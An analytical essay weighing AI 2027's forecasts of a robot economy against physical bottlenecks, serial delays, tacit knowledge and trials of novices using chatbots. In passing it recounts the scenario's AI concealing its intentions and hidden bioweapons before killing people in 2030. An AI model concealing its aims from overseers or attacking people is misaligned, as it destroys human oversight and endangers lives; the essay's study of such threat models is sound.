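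People do much of the early building work, with Agent-5 directing them in detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and faster while they can buy materials and equipment from outside. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean.

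In the appendix, the authors compare this with the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks and redirected raw materials and transport. In their story, superintelligences manage a similar conversion about five times as fast. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in spring 1941 and was finishing about one bomber an hour in 1944. At five times the speed, a plant like that would go from the start of construction to full output in about seven months instead of three years. The authors call the fivefold figure a reasonable guess "taking into account bottlenecks etc.", but they don't list the bottlenecks and say they are very uncertain.

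They compare growth after the conversion with several other doubling times. The world economy doubles about every twenty years, and the economies of fast-growing countries such as China have sometimes doubled in less than ten. Populations of plants and insects can double in weeks. They even consider an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans within two months, but their story doesn't depend on it.

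Their comparison with a car factory uses Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which has 4.5 million square feet of floor. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million and weighs 365,000 tons, so at the same weight per square foot the plant would weigh about 590,000 tons. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in about five months. They suspect the real time is shorter, because a skyscraper needs heavier supports than a factory.

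The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the last stage of production. It omits the weight of other companies' mines, steel mills and chip plants. The output is also cars, which can't be used to build another car plant. The time would be longer than five months if the calculation included the suppliers and counted only output that helps to build new factories. The story's figure of about a year leaves some room for this, but the appendix doesn't show whether it leaves enough.

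The insects and algae are weaker evidence. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, discusses a similar comparison with fruit flies. It treats the comparison as proof that physical things can double very quickly, but expresses doubt that it carries over to AI. It also warns of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a different comparison.

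In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't think a robot economy would run out of raw materials. They expect it to start with ore from human mines. By the time it needed more, they expect millions of superintelligences to have found new deposits, sent mining robots to the seabed and developed better ways of processing ore. The footnote gives no tonnages or estimate of how long it takes to open a mine.

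AI 2027 acknowledges that its forecast is very uncertain. It compares the task to asking the inventors of the steam engine when the first modern car factory would exist and how long it would take to make its own weight in cars. Its scenario also includes some obstacles. New medicines arrive every week, but the American drug regulator is still "excruciatingly slow", and Chinese developers struggle with smuggled and outdated chips.

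The critics are wrong if they mean that AI 2027 contains nothing about physical production. Their criticism is better supported on the details Hotz writes about, because the appendix contains no construction time for a factory, no freight times and no limit on the supply of any particular component.

### What an intelligence explosion needs

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain already has a great deal of hardware when its research starts to accelerate. By late 2025 its datacentres hold the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip for AI work) and draw 2 gigawatts of power. They have cost $100 billion, and OpenBrain is building more to at least double them during 2026.

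The forecast intelligence explosion lasts about a year, so much of the research would have to run on chips that companies had already installed or ordered. A supplier's mistake, such as sending the wrong bracket, would not stop software from improving software. But the supply of chips matters a good deal, and the forecasters have quantified it twice.

AI 2027 estimates, in an appendix on verifying compliance with a treaty, that a hidden datacentre with 5 percent of the previous computing power would do research roughly 5 percent as fast, at least in the short run. AI 2040 estimates a smaller effect, with a tenfold cut in computing power making the intelligence explosion six times slower. If the slowdown follows a power law, the exponent is about 0.78, and a twentyfold cut, to 5 percent of the computing power, would leave research at about 10 percent of its former speed, twice the AI 2027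 figure.

The later estimate also implies, roughly, that if a lack of electricity or memory chips left AI companies with half the computing power the forecasters expected, an explosion that would have taken 12 months would take a little over 20. The team's 80 percent interval for the effect of a tenfold cut gives a range of about 17 to 22 months. That would be a long delay for a forecast that names a particular year, but it would not prevent the explosion.

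*The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives reasons to expect the physical stage to start later and run more slowly at first. A company can copy a useful AI as soon as it has trained it, but Forethought expects manufacturers to need years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even after somebody develops a perfect one. Building a complex factory from nothing also takes longer than training an AI system, which currently takes months.

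In Forethought's first stage, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Robots then replace the workers, and factories run by themselves. AI 2027 describes a similar sequence, in which people in augmented-reality glasses help to build the early factories. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the cost of robots recently fell by 40 percent in a year, when the bank had earlier forecast a fall of 15 to 20 percent.

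The two explosions are connected because new factories eventually supply more energy and chips, which speed up AI research again. An objection to the factory forecasts can therefore weaken a forecast about the later part of an intelligence explosion, but it has much less effect on a forecast about the first year.

### Parts, freight and inertia

Most of the problems Hotz lists, from wrong parts to a three-week shipment by boat, involve making and moving physical goods. In the same post, he calls all of the problems manageable but doubts that faster thinkers would get through them much sooner.

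Money can shorten some of the waits. Hotz himself mentions air freight as the alternative to the boat. Planners with trillions of dollars would presumably pay for it when they needed a small part urgently, but they could not move a continent's worth of steel that way.

Spare parts reduce delays from faults and wrong deliveries. Suppose a machine needs 20 different parts and each delivery has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9^20, or 12 percent, so the builders will usually have to wait for at least one replacement. If they order every part from two independent suppliers, the chance that both send the wrong one is 1 percent, and the chance of having a full working set rises to 82 percent. Ordering duplicates is easy for one machine but harder when the whole economy is short of parts.

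The three months Hotz gives for making a chip are harder to avoid. Ordering twice as many chips gets the buyer more of them, but no sooner. The delay also affects both stages, since datacentres and robots need chips.

*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) makes the broadest physical argument against AI 2027. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, has always assumed that machines could become better than the best humans. He complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. He thinks they treat the physical world as something a superintelligence could hack, like a computer. Kaveh says that hauling enough material across the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being noticed.

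Kaveh is right that AI 2027 gives the killing little space, only part of one paragraph. He is less fair in claiming that such authors assume a superintelligence could duplicate global supply chains overnight. In AI 2027, the robot economy grows publicly, with governments' permission, for about two years before the attack in mid-2030. The AI conceals only its intentions and a dozen biological weapons, which would weigh very little.

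The time needed to haul materials matters more to the AI's motive for attacking than to whether the attack would succeed. As Kaveh points out, the AI kills people in 2030 because its factories have reached the places where they live. If the materials took ten years longer to arrive, the AI would have this particular reason to attack ten years later. That is a good objection to the date, but it doesn't show that the attack would fail.

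Kaveh also objects to treating the world like a chess game. Some writers on AI argue that a superintelligence would find some way to defeat humanity, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. Kaveh replies that the physical world, unlike chess, has friction and shortages of material.

Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian in January 2026 that AI would need many more practical skills for something like AI 2027 to happen. He said people were starting to realise "the enormous inertia in the real world". The Irish Examiner ran the same article under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

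His remark was about how long it would take to change a whole society. Hospitals, courts and building firms could go on much as before while an AI laboratory automated its own research, so this kind of inertia is mainly a reason to doubt fast change outside the laboratory. AI 2027 overcomes the inertia by having governments waive the rules inside the zones after a military scare. A reader who doubts that governments would do this has a good reason to expect slower growth, even if the engineering would work.

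The Guardian article reported that the forecasters had moved their dates later. According to *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Antena 3's Romanian account of the article, they now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. By November they had returned to earlier dates. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the team then expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. All of these dates are for what AI systems can do, so neither change is much evidence about factories.

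### The arithmetic of waiting

A wait like the one at the chip plant is a serial delay, time taken by a step that must finish before the next begins and that faster thinking does not shorten. Suppose a team needs six attempts to get a new chip right. Each attempt takes one month of design and three months of fabrication, and the team can't begin the next design until it has tested the last chip. The whole project takes

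6 × (1 + 3) = 24 months.

An AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts each month of design to a tenth of a month, but the plant still needs three months each time, so the project takes 6 × (0.1 + 3) = 18.6 months. With an AI that thinks 200 times as fast, like Agent-5, it takes just over 18 months. Even faster thinking can't bring the total below 18 months.

A better designer might also need fewer attempts. If it works ten times as fast as a human and needs two attempts, the project takes 2 × (0.1 + 3) = 6.2 months.

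| Attempts | Speed of thinking | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Human | 24 months |
| 6 | 10 times human | 18.6 months |
| 6 | 200 times human | 18 months |
| 2 | Human | 8 months |
| 2 | 10 times human | 6.2 months |

Most of the time saved comes from making fewer attempts. A team that thinks at human speed but gets the chip right on the second try finishes in 8 months, well before an AI that thinks 200 times as fast but needs six tries. Hotz is right that an AI can't make the boat go faster, but his remark leaves out that the AI might need to send it less often.

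The result also depends on how much of the project's time goes to thinking. If each attempt took three months of design and one month of fabrication, the project would still take 24 months at human speed. Thinking ten times faster would then cut it to 7.8 months, even with the same number of attempts. Chips support Hotz's argument much better than a product that engineers can print in an afternoon would.

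Engineers can reduce the number of attempts they need by simulating a design before making it, or by learning from the records of earlier failures. They can also save time by making ten versions at once and testing them all after the same three months. This uses ten times as much material and space in the plant, and it doesn't help if the result of one test determines what to try next. How far an AI could replace trials with reasoning depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put fully into words.

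Chess also has a serial limit. Thinking faster does not give a player two moves in a row, and a grandmaster beats a beginner by choosing better moves. But chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules, while an engineer may not find out that a chip warps in the oven until it has been through one. This missing information makes Kaveh's complaint stronger, because it explains why a cleverer engineer might still need many tests.

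In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander describes an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories. By the same arithmetic, a century has room for 400 consecutive three-month cycles, and a year has room for 4. In any field that needed a long series of these cycles, the AI would have to manage with about a hundredth as many as people would use, or run each one much faster.

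### How fast factories could copy themselves

Epoch AI considers a similar question about whole technologies in an essay responding to the common claim that, within a few years of automating AI research, the world will have molecular machines, spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, and structures that capture most of the sun's energy. Epoch AI splits this claim into two steps and thinks the first, that automated research would make AI much better very quickly, is quite plausible. The second step, from very capable AI to the machines themselves, is the "missing half" of the essay's title, because the writers find that almost nobody works out how hard a specific technology would be to build.

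This is close to Hotz's complaint, and it comes from people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. They want researchers to define one technology exactly, state the number and speed of the AI workers and the equipment they control, and then estimate how long the work would take.

They give two cases where people did something like this successfully. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space but gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they were used. The writers admit that they picked successes, and that such work is better for showing that a machine is possible than for predicting when it will exist. AI 2027 predicted specific years, which is harder.

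The essay also has an answer to the chess problem. Nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of, but researchers can ask what a billion AIs would achieve if each were only as good as the top human experts. A smarter workforce could also build any technology that this one could build within a few years. For technologies that would take this workforce longer, the remaining disagreement is about how much the extra intelligence would help.

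Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of this kind, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in size within weeks. This result covers one design for producing energy. A whole economy needs many other things, and the slowest to grow will usually hold up the rest. If solar power doubled every four weeks and chip plants doubled every year, after a year there would be about 8,000 times as much power but only twice as many chips.

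A later estimate covers more of the economy. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, concludes from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. One can get such a figure by calculating how long existing plant and machinery would take to produce enough to double the stock. In an invented example, machinery worth $100 produces $110 of new machinery in a year while $10 of the old machinery wears out, so the stock doubles to $200.

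Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because people consume most of what it produces and because new machines need workers. Binder's estimate assumes that robots do this work, but does not establish when they will be able to. AI might be able to do all human office work before robots' hands are good enough.

It is also unclear who would want so many factories. In the comments under *The AI industrial explosion*, a LessWrong post about maximum growth rates, one reader doubted that the people in control of AI would keep building. Another replied that governments and companies might have an arms race, which can absorb any amount of production, or might want to remake the world to suit an ideology or religion. *AI 2027* partly answers the objection, since an arms race drives roughly the first year of robot production in its scenario.

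AI 2040 also projects fast growth, with world output increasing 200-fold during the 2030s. That works out at 70 percent a year, or a doubling about every 16 months. A reader of the AI Futures Project launch post quoted the rest of that footnote, which attributes the figure to the authors' economic model and adds that output would grow even faster if governments had not agreed on severe limits to robot production. AI 2040 therefore projects that a treaty will limit robot production, while Hotz expects suppliers and shipping to limit it even without a treaty.

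RAND, an American research organisation, got a very different answer from a growth model for 2025 to 2045. In its simulations, embracing AI agents could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. For an economy growing by about 3.5 percent a year, that would cut the doubling time from twenty years to roughly ten. RAND warns that its scenarios are stylised and not predictions. The difference between ten years and Binder's one year is probably due in large part to the starting point, since Binder assumes an economy that no longer needs human workers.

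### Robot production today

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years, averaged across robot types. The paper forecasts that output cannot grow much faster than current trends until new factories open.

Most components would not limit robot production. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a robot's joint move slowly and accurately. Current supplies would allow about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, 30 times the present output, and about 750,000 four-legged ones. Epoch AI expects these limits to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

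The million robots a month in AI 2027 come to 12 million a year. If they were all humanoid, that would be 24 times the ceiling and about 720 times present output. A 720-fold increase takes about nine and a half doublings, or 28 years at today's average pace. To do it in two years, manufacturers would have to double output every two and a half months. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because AI 2027's robots come in various forms, and some would be easier to make than humanoids.

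If each robot weighed 70 kilograms, a year's production would weigh 840,000 tonnes, a little over half the weight of the cars that leave the Shanghai plant in a year. A country with several large car factories has enough steel and floor space to build them, but not enough gears. Its AI would have to convert other factories to make gears or design a joint that works without them. A new joint would need testing, and it is uncertain how many attempts the AI would need.

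The robots also have to be able to do the work. The discussion summary in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives two forecasters' predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. In AI 2027, people at first do the physical work that robots can't, but a self-sufficient robot economy could not rely on human labor.

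The doubling times in the various estimates differ enormously:

| What doubles | Doubling time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| World economy today | About 20 years | Comparison used by Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Economy with AI agents | About 10 years | Today's growth plus the increase in the RAND model |
| Robot output today | About 3 years | Average across types from Epoch AI |
| World economy in AI 2040 | About 16 months | 200-fold growth in ten years |
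| Self-sufficient robot economy in AI 2027 | About a year | Guess by Kokotajlo and colleagues from several comparisons |
| Fully automated economy | About a year | Binder, from US industrial data |
| Minimal solar power system | Weeks | Binder's design, as reported by Epoch AI |

Unlike the insects and algae, Binder's estimate gives some support to AI 2027's yearly doubling. But his estimate is for an economy that is already fully automated, and AI 2027 needs yearly doubling soon after superintelligence arrives. It also needs construction to become much faster. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there about three and a half years later, in late 2024. If every chip plant took that long and the number of plants had to double every year, the plants under construction at any moment would need about ten times the capacity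 of all those already running, which no economy could sustain.

If AI made construction five times as fast, a plant would take about eight months to build. The capacity under construction would then need to be only about 60 percent of the capacity already running, which is demanding but possible. Yearly doubling therefore depends heavily on construction becoming roughly five times as fast. The paper's fivefold figure is a guess about converting factories, and the appendix gives no calculation to support it.

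## Whether reasoning can replace hands-on experience

When physical tests are slow, fast progress depends on AI getting things right in a few tries. Geohot's bicycle tyre joke expresses doubt that it can, presumably because even good advice from a superintelligence doesn't give anyone manual skill.

The joke raises two questions: how much a clever mind can work out about the physical world from very little evidence, and whether it can teach someone a practical skill. Writers have mostly argued about the first question, but the best evidence concerns the second.

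### Two essays from 2008

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, set out the sceptical view in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He thought a very intelligent machine might well emerge long before 2045, but he disagreed with other people about what would happen the day after. In a scenario he quoted, a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design proteins, emails orders to commercial laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a tiny machine that can build better machines.

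Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems, which he thought confused intelligence with work. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Similarly, he argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. An AI could simulate a cell very quickly, but somebody would have to check the simulations against real cells, which grow at their own pace. He expected AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, but ruled out instant results.

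In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, another version of the argument, Kelly also suggests that clever people overrate intelligence because they credit it with their own success.

Protein folding is a mixed case. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most proteins, which used to require slow laboratory work. But it learned to do this from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

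Eliezer Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view four months before Kelly's post, in *That Alien Message* (2008). His short story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker carries one bit of a message. After about seven weeks the message stops at 4,194,304 bits, which form a kind of picture of another universe. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the time the fifth arrives, physicists have worked out enough of that universe's laws to know roughly what the picture will look like.

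Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to him. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit, because each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But repeated halving narrows them quickly, so ten bits are enough to pick out one possibility from 1,024, and twenty are enough for about a million.

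The story assumes much faster thinking than AI 2027 does. Its humans take control of the aliens' world in three alien days, which last half a billion years for the humans, so they think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. At 200 times human speed, Agent-5 would have only 20 months' worth of thinking time in three days.

The humans in the story also depend on the aliens for experimental results and physical work. They read the aliens' physics papers, send instructions to the aliens' laboratories, and trick an alien into mixing vials that arrive by post. Yudkowsky's story is therefore less opposed to Kelly's argument than it first appears, though the two would disagree about how many new experiments a superintelligence would need.

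### What the apple leaves out

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, examined the falling apple in 2023. Newton's theory holds that masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples appears to show the reverse, since they move towards the ground and not towards each other. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds this would move each of them about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure for the distance is roughly ten times too small, which doesn't affect the point.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder.

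More video of the same kind doesn't help much, because frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. To measure the gravitational attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal also reveals that the post's two example pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, were made with computer graphics software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

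Some of this misses Yudkowsky's claim, which was that the AI would consider general relativity, not that it would confirm it. titotal's suggestion that the apples might be falling because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship even supports Yudkowsky, since the similarity between gravity and acceleration led Einstein to general relativity. titotal also agrees that an AI could deduce the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experiments, and that no real AI would have only two pictures.

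An engineer with a faulty component needs more than a list of possible causes, because the repair depends on which one is right. Yudkowsky's rule about bits can be used to estimate how much testing it takes to find out. A test that a component either passes or fails supplies at most one bit. If 64 causes are equally likely, finding the right one takes at least six such tests on average, however intelligent the engineer is, because 2^6 = 64. If each test takes three months and has to wait for the previous one, six tests take 18 months.

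An engineer can reduce the number of tests needed in two ways. One is to rule out causes in advance, from theory or old records. If 60 of the causes are ruled out, only two tests are needed. The other is to record temperatures, vibrations and pictures as well as the result, which can give much more than one bit of information per test. A superintelligence would probably be very good at both, but it would still depend on the records existing and on somebody having fitted the sensors.

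### An essay about stairs

Hotz complains that reality has "lots of finicky details". John Salvatier made the same point nine years earlier in *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (2017). As a teenager, Salvatier spent much of his time helping his father replace fences, dig trenches and build floors and sheds. He uses basement stairs as an example of something that looks simple until you try to build it. He thinks overlooked details are why people get stuck intellectually, even when they are the best in the world at what they do.

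Salvatier also gives the example of boiling water. He explains that water in a very clean glass vessel gets considerably hotter than the familiar 100 °C before it boils, and then boils in small explosions. A drop trapped between two other liquids can reach at least 300 °C without boiling.

Salvatier has also worked on AI forecasting. He was the second author of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a well-known survey of when machine-learning researchers expected AI to outperform people. He also co-wrote a 2025 paper with Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, several of whom worked at AI Impacts, a forecasting group in Berkeley. Somebody reposted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people interested in AI forecasts could read it.

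So at least one person close to AI forecasting had built things and thought hard about what that taught him. This counts against the broad version of Hotz's charge, that such people have never encountered the problem. It is only weak evidence about the AI 2040 authors, who may have read the essay and still left the details out of their estimates. Salvatier's closing advice, reprinted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), would suit both sides. He recommends finding out which details seem important to a smart person who seems badly wrong.

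In *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, Venkatesh Rao offers as a counterpoint an elaborate video generated by code short enough to fit in a tweet, though he admits that the code also relies on a library. If the physical world is similar, a mind that finds the underlying rules can predict a great deal from them. Those rules help less with repairing a particular bicycle than with predicting how water behaves in general, because the mechanic needs to know which nut has rusted.

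The boiling example also shows that books can contain surprising physical details. A language model trained on the right books can describe superheated water without any physical experience of boiling water. Hands-on experience has a stronger advantage over reading when the important details were never written down.

### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

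In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists in depth, and later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that had supplied them with information. He compared how each laboratory had obtained its knowledge with whether its laser worked. The laser was a good subject for this comparison because it either produces a beam or doesn't.

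Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was already a considerable literature. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Of the twelve transfers of useful knowledge Collins mapped, four involved people moving for a long period.

Scientists described two failed attempts to learn how to build the laser from a person who had all the details but had never built one. Another British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to operate, and gave up.

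Secrecy is part of the explanation. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done the work, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists who feared competition answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Better articles would have solved some of this, and one later article included scale drawings and part numbers. Even so, an American laboratory that used it began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

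Other information was missing because the experts didn't know it mattered. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory realised only from experience that another group's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that everybody had thought insignificant. The precision of the electrodes, by contrast, mattered less than one British laboratory believed. It had received equations for their shape, along with the impression that they had to be very precise, and could not make them. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both worked perfectly. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

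*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes an even longer delay. Western laboratories took about 20 years, until the summer of 1999, to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

These cases support Hotz. A chatbot that has read everything about a machine is like the middlemen who had all the details and had never built one. But telephone calls helped the laser builders, even though a call can't convey a feel for metalwork. The builders could ask about the problem they were facing and get an answer from someone who had solved it. An AI could answer such questions too, if it had learned from enough people's failures.

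The study also has limits, and Collins points out several of them himself. He chose a new, experimental field because it would illustrate his argument well, and he doesn't claim it is typical of science. He also says a laboratory might conceivably build the laser from publications alone. He had no comparison group that received complete instructions, so his results can't separate the effect of tacit knowledge from that of poor or deliberately incomplete articles.

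Collins said in a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about following formulae. The comparison has become less helpful to sceptics, because AI systems have learned languages from text. According to Keith Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book, Collins puts more weight on knowledge that belongs to a society as a whole and lets people interpret social situations, which he thinks machines can't do. Getting a supplier to admit a mistake might need a lot of this knowledge, while changing a tyre needs very little.

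### Novices with chatbots

The most direct test of Hotz's suspicion so far is a randomised trial in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

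The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three of the five tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hurt, but the result was surprising given the expectations for that sequence.

| Completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
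| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people selected for high measured accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but they were too optimistic about both the novices and the AI. A comparison like this could justify correcting forecasts about physical work, but it covers only one trial. The people who overestimated the results also included experts in the subject, so lack of experience can't fully explain the error.

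Other results were better for AI. On the easiest of the three core tasks, growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the share of people who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

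Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a task that 10 percent of novices can do unaided, this means 14 percent with AI, though the true figure could be from about 7 to 26 percent. The interval includes no effect, but the model gives an 86 percent chance that AI helps at least a little.

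The low success rates made the trial much less informative than its size suggests. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The result makes a very large benefit from these chatbots unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

Some of the reasons for the poor result are unrelated to hands-on skill. On one task, the AI group ordered materials sooner but chose correctly no more often, because the chatbots often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. A more accurate chatbot would fix this. Other findings seem to reflect a lack of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those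 without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The researchers had also expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without one. A skill that experts regard as tacit may be easier to learn from videos and repeated attempts than they think. Changing a tyre is probably easier still, because there are many videos to copy, so Hotz's bicycle supports his argument less well than his warped chips do.

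The trial's results may not apply to later models. It began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Companies have since released far more capable models, though nobody can yet test a superintelligent adviser like the one in Hotz's joke. People may also have become better at using AI. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the chatbot to examine, although those who used AI more heavily did not do noticeably better. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate what the best AI could achieve.

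AI had a clearer advantage in a much smaller comparison, Project Fetch, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Eight Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts formed two teams and tried to make a robot dog fetch a ball. The team that could use Claude, Anthropic's model, finished seven of eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. With only two teams, the difference could easily come from who was in them. Much of the work was also programming, which AI was already good at, and the dog could already walk.

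### Experts and machines

These trials resemble the early factories in AI 2027, where Agent-5 directs people through augmented-reality glasses. Hong and colleagues mention augmented reality as a possible way to make AI more useful to novices. An adviser that watches participants work could correct mistakes they would not think to describe to a chatbot. The poor results of 2025 give reason to doubt that such direction would work immediately, but Agent-5 is supposed to be vastly more capable than the AI in these trials, and its workforce would include experienced builders.

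Experienced people might gain more from AI than novices do, because they can recognise a wrong answer and know which question to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason trained researchers have reported better results with AI than the participants in their trial did. The trial didn't include any experts, so it can't confirm the explanation. The laser builders were experts and benefited from advice about the one thing they couldn't do, but that advice came from people who had built lasers.

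None of these studies shows what machines can do alone. A robot's skill might be as hard to put into words as a mechanic's, because the robot would store it in the weights of a neural network. But a manufacturer can copy those weights to every robot of the same design. The British laboratories each had to learn to make electrodes separately, and one never managed it. If one robot spent six months learning the same job, thousands of others could have the skill a day later. So once one robot has learned each skill, tacit knowledge might delay a robot economy much less than it delays people.

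It is uncertain how soon robots will learn hands-on skills. Erdil expects them to fold laundry in 2027, but folding is a forgiving task because a crooked fold does no damage and a robot can practise on thousands of similar shirts. Repairs are harder because each fault may be new. A good test would give robots faults that were not in their training and count how many attempts each repair took. The results would help to estimate how long it would take to get the parts of a robot economy working.

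## How the AI Futures authors' dated predictions have fared

AI 2027's authors have made predictions about dates that have now passed. Most concern software, and some concern chips, datacentres and money. Nobody can yet compare the scenario's robot factories with real ones, because they don't appear in the story until 2028.

### How to score a forecaster

A good test of a forecaster uses questions fixed before anyone knows the answers. Each question needs a closing date, a rule for deciding the outcome, and a probability or a number from the forecaster. The score must count every prediction, because people tend to remember their successes.

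*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that met most of these conditions. Adam Binksmith directs AI Digest, a website about developments in AI, and Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland co-wrote AI 2027. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they collected predictions about the end of 2025. For one question, respondents predicted the best score that any AI would reach on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with one attempt allowed at each problem. OpenAI had reported 71.7 percent for its o3 model, but the organisers rejected that figure because o3 had made five attempts at each problem.

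A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the events they call 70 percent likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

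The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

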